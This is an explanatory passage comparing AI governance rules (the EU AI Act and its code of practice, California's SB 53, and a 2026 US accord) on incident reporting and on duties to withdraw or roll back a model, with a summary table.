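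Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. They also agree to deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

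Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

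As a side effect, SB 53 makes specific rollback promises legally riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises in its framework to restore an older model within a day can break the law by taking two, a risk it avoids by promising no particular speed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to explain how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European code, has to serve as both a legal document and a safety plan, so lawyers may prefer general wording even where engineers would benefit from a number.

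The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These terms do not oblige companies to withdraw a model, although the standards could still require auditors to check for such a duty.

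| Rule | Withdrawal of a model | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can order it | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories promise it when risks are unacceptable | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | No requirement | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| US accord (voluntary) | Not among the reported terms | Outside audits |

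Even the European power to order a model's withdrawal doesn't require rollback readiness, because a company could comply by switching the model off, without having a safe predecessor, spare machines or a rehearsed plan for its customers. These rules also don't include anything like the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices. The US government can still force a withdrawal by other means, such as the export-control directive that, according to Bike4Mind, led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.
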